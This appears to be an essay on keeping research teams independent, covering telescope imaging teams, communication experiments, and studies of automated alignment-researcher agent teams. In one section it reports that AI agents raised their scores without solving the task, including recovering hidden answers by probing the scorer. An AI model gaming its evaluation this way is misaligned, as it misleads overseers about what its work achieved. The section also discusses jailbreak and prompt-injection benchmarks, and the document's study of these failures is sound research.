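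The Event Horizon Telescope project used a delay specifically to keep its four imaging teams independent. Its radio telescopes captured only part of the information needed to make an image of a black hole, so many different images fit the data. Someone who expected a bright ring might easily have chosen a method that produced one.

The project therefore kept the teams apart until each had its own image, and the images were similar. Such agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between teams that talk as they work. A team has to make many small choices, sometimes between options that look equally reasonable. Even without cheating, a team that knows the others have found a ring may keep adjusting its method until a ring appears and then stop.

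Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose a team working alone reports a ring 90% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. An observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a ring. All four teams then report one.

| How the teams worked | The observer's confidence that the ring is real |
|---|---|
| All separately | 99.8% |
| In contact, with a 50% chance that the last three just followed the first | 88.5% |
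| In contact, and the last three certainly followed the first | 81.8% |
| All separately, but with a 5% chance of a fault in the data that makes every team see a ring | 92.9% |

If the last three teams follow the first, their reports add nothing. Even the possibility that they did removes most of the value of the teams' agreement, because the observer can't tell whether it happened. The last row shows that isolating the teams can't protect against faulty observations. All four teams used the same ones, so a fault in them could have misled every team.

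The teams had also tried their methods on test data, which guards against a different danger, that a method produces the same picture whatever data it is given. Because the teams knew what the test images should look like, they could find and correct such a method, but only if some of the test images contained no ring.

Psychologists use a similar design to check whether a finding replicates. In "many labs" projects, several groups test the same hypothesis separately and compare their results at the end.

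Alignment has at least one example too. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, four teams separately looked for a hidden objective in a language model, a problem with a known answer. Models of this kind could serve the same purpose as the test images. Teams would first practise on several models with planted objectives and some without, then examine a new model whose objectives nobody knows. If they all submitted their findings on the same day, a developer would learn much more from their agreement than from four reports written in turn, each by people who had read the earlier ones.

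This design is much less useful for deciding which research agenda to support, because nobody can make a test set of agendas known to succeed or fail. Four groups could still write separate assessments of an agenda before comparing them, as reviewers sometimes do, but they couldn't first find out how reliable their methods are.

### Contact every third round

The telescope's teams met once, at the end. Researchers who are still looking for a solution may need to meet more often, because one group's partial success can help another. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested different amounts of contact in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*. Stafford describes the experiment in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*. Participants had to solve the travelling salesman problem by finding the shortest route that visits every point on a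 map and returns to the start. They could see at once whether a new route was shorter. But the problem is a rugged landscape, because small improvements to a good route often don't lead to the best one, which may look completely different.

Participants worked in groups of three for 17 rounds of 50 seconds each and could not discuss anything. Depending on the group, they saw the other members' current routes every round, every third round, or never.

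| Contact | Best route in the group | Average route |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | Somebody found the shortest possible route in 33.3% of trials | Good, because members copied each other's successes |
| Every third round | Better in the end than with constant contact | Nearly as good as with constant contact |
| None | Somebody found the shortest possible route in 44.1% of trials | Worst, because nobody benefited from another member's success |

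The difference between the two percentages is larger than it looks. If three people who never communicate succeed 44.1% of the time, each has a 17.6% chance alone, and two would succeed 32% of the time. A group of three in constant contact was therefore about as likely to find the best route as two people working separately.

Bernstein and colleagues also looked at how much of the shortest possible route was present somewhere in the group. Even a long route can contain a stretch of the shortest one, which another member can notice and copy. In groups with constant contact, these stretches soon disappeared from the routes of everyone behind the leader, so the leader had nothing left to learn from them. Groups without contact kept the stretches, but members couldn't see them in one another's routes. Groups with contact every third round kept more of them than groups with constant contact, and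 their best route still improved.

This experiment supports delay more directly than the simulations with sparse networks do, because everyone in a group eventually saw everyone else's work. However, participants who copied a shorter route knew that it was shorter, while alignment researchers who copy a successful-looking method from another group rely on a proxy, and the method may only be better at satisfying that proxy. Periods of separate work don't solve this problem, but they make it less likely that everyone adopts the same flawed method at once.

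The time scale is also very different. Participants worked alone for a minute or two between contacts, and the whole task took about a quarter of an hour, so the result doesn't show that research groups should talk to each other every third month. The right interval presumably depends on how long someone needs to develop an idea far enough not to drop it immediately for one that looks better.

Stafford also describes a study by Beheim (2025) of 400 years of opening moves in the board game Go. The variety of openings grew as more people in more countries took up the game. It later collapsed as international play, online games and then superhuman Go programs brought players into larger communities. Part of this collapse may have been progress, since players have good reason to drop an opening they learn is bad. But the collapse shows that a field can try fewer things even when it has more members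 than ever.

### How long to wait

Angere and Olsson's *Publish late, publish rarely!* uses a model in which people investigate a yes-or-no question and tell each other which answer they believe, not what they have observed. They treat each report as independent evidence, so they may count a mistaken belief several times as it spreads. Under these assumptions, it is plausible that people should report seldom, and only when they are fairly sure. A researcher who tests the 60% method and announces her verdict after 10 trials is wrong 16.6% of the time. After 40 trials she is wrong 7.4% of the time, and after 100 trials, 1.7%.

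The case for waiting is weaker when researchers publish their data along with their conclusions. Colleagues can then see that ten trials don't prove much, and can add those trials to their own data. A field could therefore delay verdicts, such as which agenda is most promising, but publish measurements right away.

Of the kinds of withholding considered here, the evidence favours short delays with a fixed end, which groups agree on in advance and apply to one question at a time. The telescope project and the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues both used such delays, and people in both saw each other's work. Permanent secrecy gives up the benefit of combining results. Delays for safety may still be right when a result is dangerous, but they usually have no fixed end, and the person who decides when to end them is often the one most worried about the result.

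Even a short delay does some harm when there is a deadline. Someone who must decide before the four researchers have pooled their first results, and who can ask only one of them, gets the wrong answer more than twice as often as she would after pooling. A developer about to release a system is in this position, and results that arrive a month after the release are hardly more useful to her than no results at all.

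Separate teams also repeat each other's work. If only twelve people know a subject well enough to evaluate a model, splitting them into four isolated teams leaves three people on each, and each team has to write its own software and learn from its own mistakes. This duplication is worthwhile when the answer is very important and a shared mistake is likely. For routine work, most of those twelve people would be more useful on something new.

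Organisers can shorten the delay by setting a date instead of waiting for every team to finish. Suppose three teams need two, three and six months. If they all hand in what they have after three months, the developer gets two complete reports and one partial one, whereas waiting for the slowest team would double the delay. A neutral organisation could keep each report sealed until the date, so that no team loses credit for finishing early. It could also be allowed to open a report at once if the team has found an urgent danger, since people using a faulty system shouldn't have to wait for the other teams.

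## Automated alignment researchers given different starting points

In an experiment it published in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave each AI agent in a team of researchers a different starting direction, but let all of them read each other's results throughout. Sealed reports and fixed dates, by contrast, make teams independent by keeping them apart for a while. The agents were all copies of one language model, so Anthropic could also run a second team without the directions and compare the two. Neither Refine nor the grant programmes had such a comparison.

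### The task and its score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. In scalable oversight, people are the weak teacher, so a method that lets a strong student learn well from a poor teacher might help there too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. On the main dataset, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. The agents had to train the student without correct answers, using the teacher's unreliable ones and what the student already knew.

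The score, "performance gap recovered", is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers. If it reaches 75% by learning from the teacher, it has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents with different directions reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, probably several times as long as the two people. The comparison between the two teams of agents is better evidence about independence.

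### One team with directions and one without

Each team consisted of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Every agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents in a team posted their findings on a shared forum and could download each other's code. A remote server scored the solutions they submitted.

In the directed team, a person gave each agent a different direction. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the researchers as calling these directions "very ambiguous and short". One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what a model already knows without showing it correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), another agent started with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity,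 and a third with reweighting the training data. The agents then decided for themselves what to try.

The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected team reached almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.69, but its agents quickly settled on similar ideas.

To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, ensembles and data filtering. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each step. This measures, in bits, how evenly the agents are spread across families. Entropy is 0 if all nine agents work in one family, 0.9 if six work in one and three in another, and 3.2 if each works in a different one. It soon collapsed in the undirected team, but not in the directed one. The directed team started with more diversity by design, so the informative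 result is that the diversity lasted.

Copies of one model tend to choose the same families of methods because they have the same inclinations. Suppose that each copy has a 70% chance of choosing self-training and a 3% chance of choosing each of the other ten families. Nine copies that choose separately will cover 3.4 families on average. Nine researchers who were equally likely to choose any family would cover 6.3, and it would take about 25 copies to match them. If a person instead assigns each of the nine copies a direction from a different family, the copies will cover nine.

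The directions seem to have worked partly because they were vague. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that worked from these did much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches such as self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced this skew but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded reasonable also failed in practice, and agents committed to them could not change course after the first bad results. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these development runs at full scale.

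Anthropic assigned the agents directions only as starting points. The agents all had the same beliefs, so their starting points did not differ as a sociologist's and a physicist's do. In the landscape model, this is like putting nine identical searchers on nine different hills.

Agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had thought would fail. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the examples whose labels fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts. Habryka's grants to Turner similarly funded directions that Habryka doubted, but Wen and colleagues could learn from a score within days that their doubts were wrong.

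The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team read each other's findings, so they don't count as nine separate trials. When a team settles on one idea, its result may also depend heavily on luck. Wen and colleagues describe five successful methods, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. An undirected team that happened to settle on the best one might have come close to the directed team's result.

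### The follow-up with seven teams of each kind

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a second study that also assigned directions. Each team of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had to retrain a small model to reduce one fault. The faults included sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user who is wrong, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it. The score was the fraction of the gap between the small model's original result and a perfect one that retraining closed, combined over several benchmarks.

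The test of research directions was on jailbreaks, for which human researchers had proposed seven methods. Seven teams received no proposal, seven received one proposal for all five agents, and seven received a different proposal for each agent. Neither form of proposal helped; the teams without proposals had the highest average score, though the three averages were within each other's margins of error.

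Five different proposals made the search broader at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for a single shared proposal. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a team | 9 | 5 |
| What each agent received | A short, vague direction | A researcher's detailed proposal |
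| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| Did the search stay diverse? | Yes | Only for about 20 methods |
| Effect on the final score | Large gain | No gain |

The August design is much stronger statistically, but it tested something different, because its agents had to implement the proposal faithfully before changing it. The April development runs had already suggested that specific ideas work worse than vague directions. All the August teams also began with a survey of earlier methods, which other agents had compiled. The survey may have reduced the benefit of a proposal and led the teams to rely on the same literature.

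The jailbreak task may also have been too easy for diversity to matter. The agents on that task switched from one common training method to another when the second worked better, so their agreement wasn't lock-in. Across all ten faults, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly a team explored and how well it scored. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But diversity fell only slightly on average after that, so the first improvements may have been the easiest.

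A more forceful way to create diversity is to forbid obvious ideas. Chen and colleagues ran teams that could train a method only if another model judged it surprising enough. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy but stayed at 41% on power seeking. In a separate audit that tested the retrained models in simulated conversations, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Because there was only one run for each fault and the two measures disagree, these results only justify further testing.

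### Findings open to everyone

Both April teams shared their findings, so the gain from assigned directions did not depend on isolation. In development runs, Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing: a database that agents could search by keyword, a more flexible search service, and a copy of all findings in every agent's sandbox. The copy worked best, because agents could browse it and come across results they would not have known to search for. All three methods made the same findings available, so the comparison was about how easily agents could read them.

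The August study included one such team, working on sycophancy. When its agents could not see each other's results, the team scored 17.1% after 150 methods, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary team. The Zollman effect would suggest the opposite result, but this is weak evidence. The comparison uses one run of each version, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a version, the results varied by more than this difference.

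Contact between the agents may still have helped remove the diversity that the five human proposals introduced. The August agents consulted a leaderboard that ranked all methods by score, which made it easy to build on the top one. In Brackbill and Centola's experiment, a leaderboard had a similar effect on people in fully connected groups. A team could publish every result without the ranking, but nobody seems to have tested this.

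Running teams with and without vague directions, and with and without the forum, could separate the effects of directions and contact. In the August study, model use cost roughly $4 an hour for each agent, so a team of five working for 48 hours cost about $960. Seven teams for each of the four combinations would cost about $27,000, plus the computing time to train the models, which is far less than a similar experiment with human research groups would cost.

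### One score for everybody

Giving researchers different directions doesn't protect them against a flaw in the score they are all trying to raise. The April agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents recovered hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But every agent could submit as often as it liked, and with so many attempts even legitimate methods could fit the test data by luck.

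Results on other tasks suggest that some of the gain was specific to the original task. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, both well above the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, and a single attempt can't rule that out.

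The August study shows that a shared measure can badly mislead a whole team. Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which text that a model processes contains hidden instructions. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two other prompt injection benchmarks, so on one of them the retrained model did worse than before. Adding agents with other ideas would not have exposed the problem, because the team would have judged those ideas by the same benchmark.

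Chen and colleagues recommend scoring agents on as many benchmarks as possible. Because alignment research relies on proxies, using many benchmarks may be a more useful form of independence than giving agents different research directions.

### Sixteen agents at the same point

He, Kuhlman and Deng (*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, 2026) directly compared the effects of starting points and networks. Mason and Watts had found that groups did better when information could reach everyone in fewer steps. He, Kuhlman and Deng repeated their experiment with 16 copies of an OpenAI language model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a point on a 101 by 101 grid and learned its payoff, which was at most 100. Each agent also saw the earlier choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The agents played on eight networks and 60 landscapes, for a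 total of 480 games.

The instructions told each agent that it was part of a network but not how to make its first choice. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, the agent chose the exact centre of the grid. The agents had not yet communicated, so cutting links could not have made their first choices differ. He et al. suggest that the model doesn't consider where the other agents are likely to begin, but it may just favour the middle.

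They then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first point at random. The average payoff rose by 9.44 points, whereas the effect of path length across all eight networks was less than 3 points. Depending on the difficulty of the landscape, groups with random starts found a point worth at least 99 in 62% to 76% of games, compared with 25% to 54% for groups that started at the centre.

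The gain is easy to understand. On the landscapes of medium difficulty, about one point in ten had a payoff of 80 or more. If all 16 agents start at the same point, and it is no better than any other, they have a 10% chance of starting that high. If they start at random, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9^16 = 81%.

Her neighbours can then follow the lucky agent, and theirs can follow them.

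Shorter paths between agents raised the average payoff significantly, but only when the agents started at random positions. Agents that all start at the centre have little to tell each other in the first few rounds. By the last round, the choice of network made no difference because nearly all the agents had gathered in the same place. He et al. found no sign that longer paths help more on more rugged landscapes, although Lazer and Friedman's simulation would predict that they do.

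Random starts and good communication therefore worked well together in this task. But every agent had exactly three neighbours in all eight networks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents are all connected to each other or completely isolated. It also used only one model and one basic prompt.

### Advice from one source

Human researchers differ from each other more than copies of a model do, but they may lose some of that diversity if they all ask the same AI system for advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates this with 100 scientists on a rugged landscape. Each scientist's research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. An AI system can advise on ten of these, for example how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to design interviews with patients.

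In each round, a scientist copies a more successful neighbour, tries a change of her own or asks the AI. She keeps a new strategy only if it improves her results. In the simplest version, the AI advises everyone to adopt the ten choices of whoever is currently doing best. This makes the leading scientist as influential as Bala and Goyal's "royal family", even if she has few direct contacts.

Uniform advice reduced transient diversity by 25% on average. It reliably improved the final results only when the two halves of the problem were nearly independent, and it helped most when scientists did not ask for it too often. When the halves were closely connected, the advice did little good, and frequent use did harm. For example, the leader's way of analysing data might suit her own interviews but not a colleague's. The colleague would reject the advice, but she would have lost a round of exploration.

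The most capable scientists, who could explore 15 of the 20 choices themselves, often did better at first with the AI but worse in the end, because the whole community had settled too early. Scientists who could explore only five had a small, lasting gain. A community that judged the AI by its first results would see a benefit in both cases.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, the AI picked at random from the strategies of the top tenth of scientists, which helped only on problems that divide neatly into separate parts. In the second, the AI told each scientist which single change would most improve her own strategy. This raised performance under a wide range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity.

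The second remedy would be hard to apply in alignment, because the simulated AI has exact information about what each change would achieve. A version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse, but the scientists could still check every suggestion immediately and reject the bad ones. The simulation probably understates the danger in this respect, because an alignment researcher may need years to discover that an assistant has given her bad advice about an agenda.

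Shared sources appear to have shaped the research in the August study. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on the same published approach. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method had the same core mechanism and drew on some of the same earlier papers. The human researchers could use AI assistants to find literature, though the idea had to be their own. The mechanism may be a good one, but the agreement is weaker evidence of that because the sources overlapped.

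Researchers can reduce the effect by writing down their own ideas before they consult an assistant, as newcomers can do before reading the consensus. They can also ask the assistant to develop an idea they already have, instead of asking it what to work on. A laboratory could give each researcher's assistant a different vague direction, as Anthropic did with its agents.

### From copies to people

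He and colleagues compared their agents with people from the original experiment, who played on different landscapes. They measured the average distance between group members' choices and how often a member chose a point within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice.

| | Distance in the first round | Distance in the last round | Choices close to a neighbour's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without the extra sentence | Almost 0 | 2 to 3 | 77% |
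| Agents told to start at random | Between 42 and 54 | 2 to 3 | 86% |
| People | 43 | 10 | 54% |

People spread out almost as widely as random choice would spread them (an average distance of about 52) without being told to. The one-sentence instruction that helped the agents so much would therefore have done little for people. People also copied less and stayed further apart to the end, and their copying was more closely associated with high payoffs than the agents' was. The agents gained so much from different starting points partly because they were so alike to begin with.

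Human alignment researchers share reading and mentors, so their choices of agenda are probably more alike than the choices of people picking points on a grid. They may therefore benefit from assigned directions, but we can't estimate how much from an experiment with copies of an AI model.

Assigning a direction to a person also risks wasting much more. In the April experiment, an agent that spent its whole run on a hopeless approach wasted about $2,000, while a human researcher could lose a year or more. She may also lack the inside view needed to do good work on an approach she doesn't believe in, and she won't have a server that scores her ideas within hours.

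These experiments are more directly relevant to laboratories that use many copies of a model to do alignment research. If ten copies prefer the same method, that may be little more informative than if one does, even if they worked in separate sandboxes. A laboratory could mix models from different developers to look for real disagreement, although these models might still share training data and literature. Each team in the studies by Wen, Chen and He used copies of a single model, so the results can't show how much mixing models would help.
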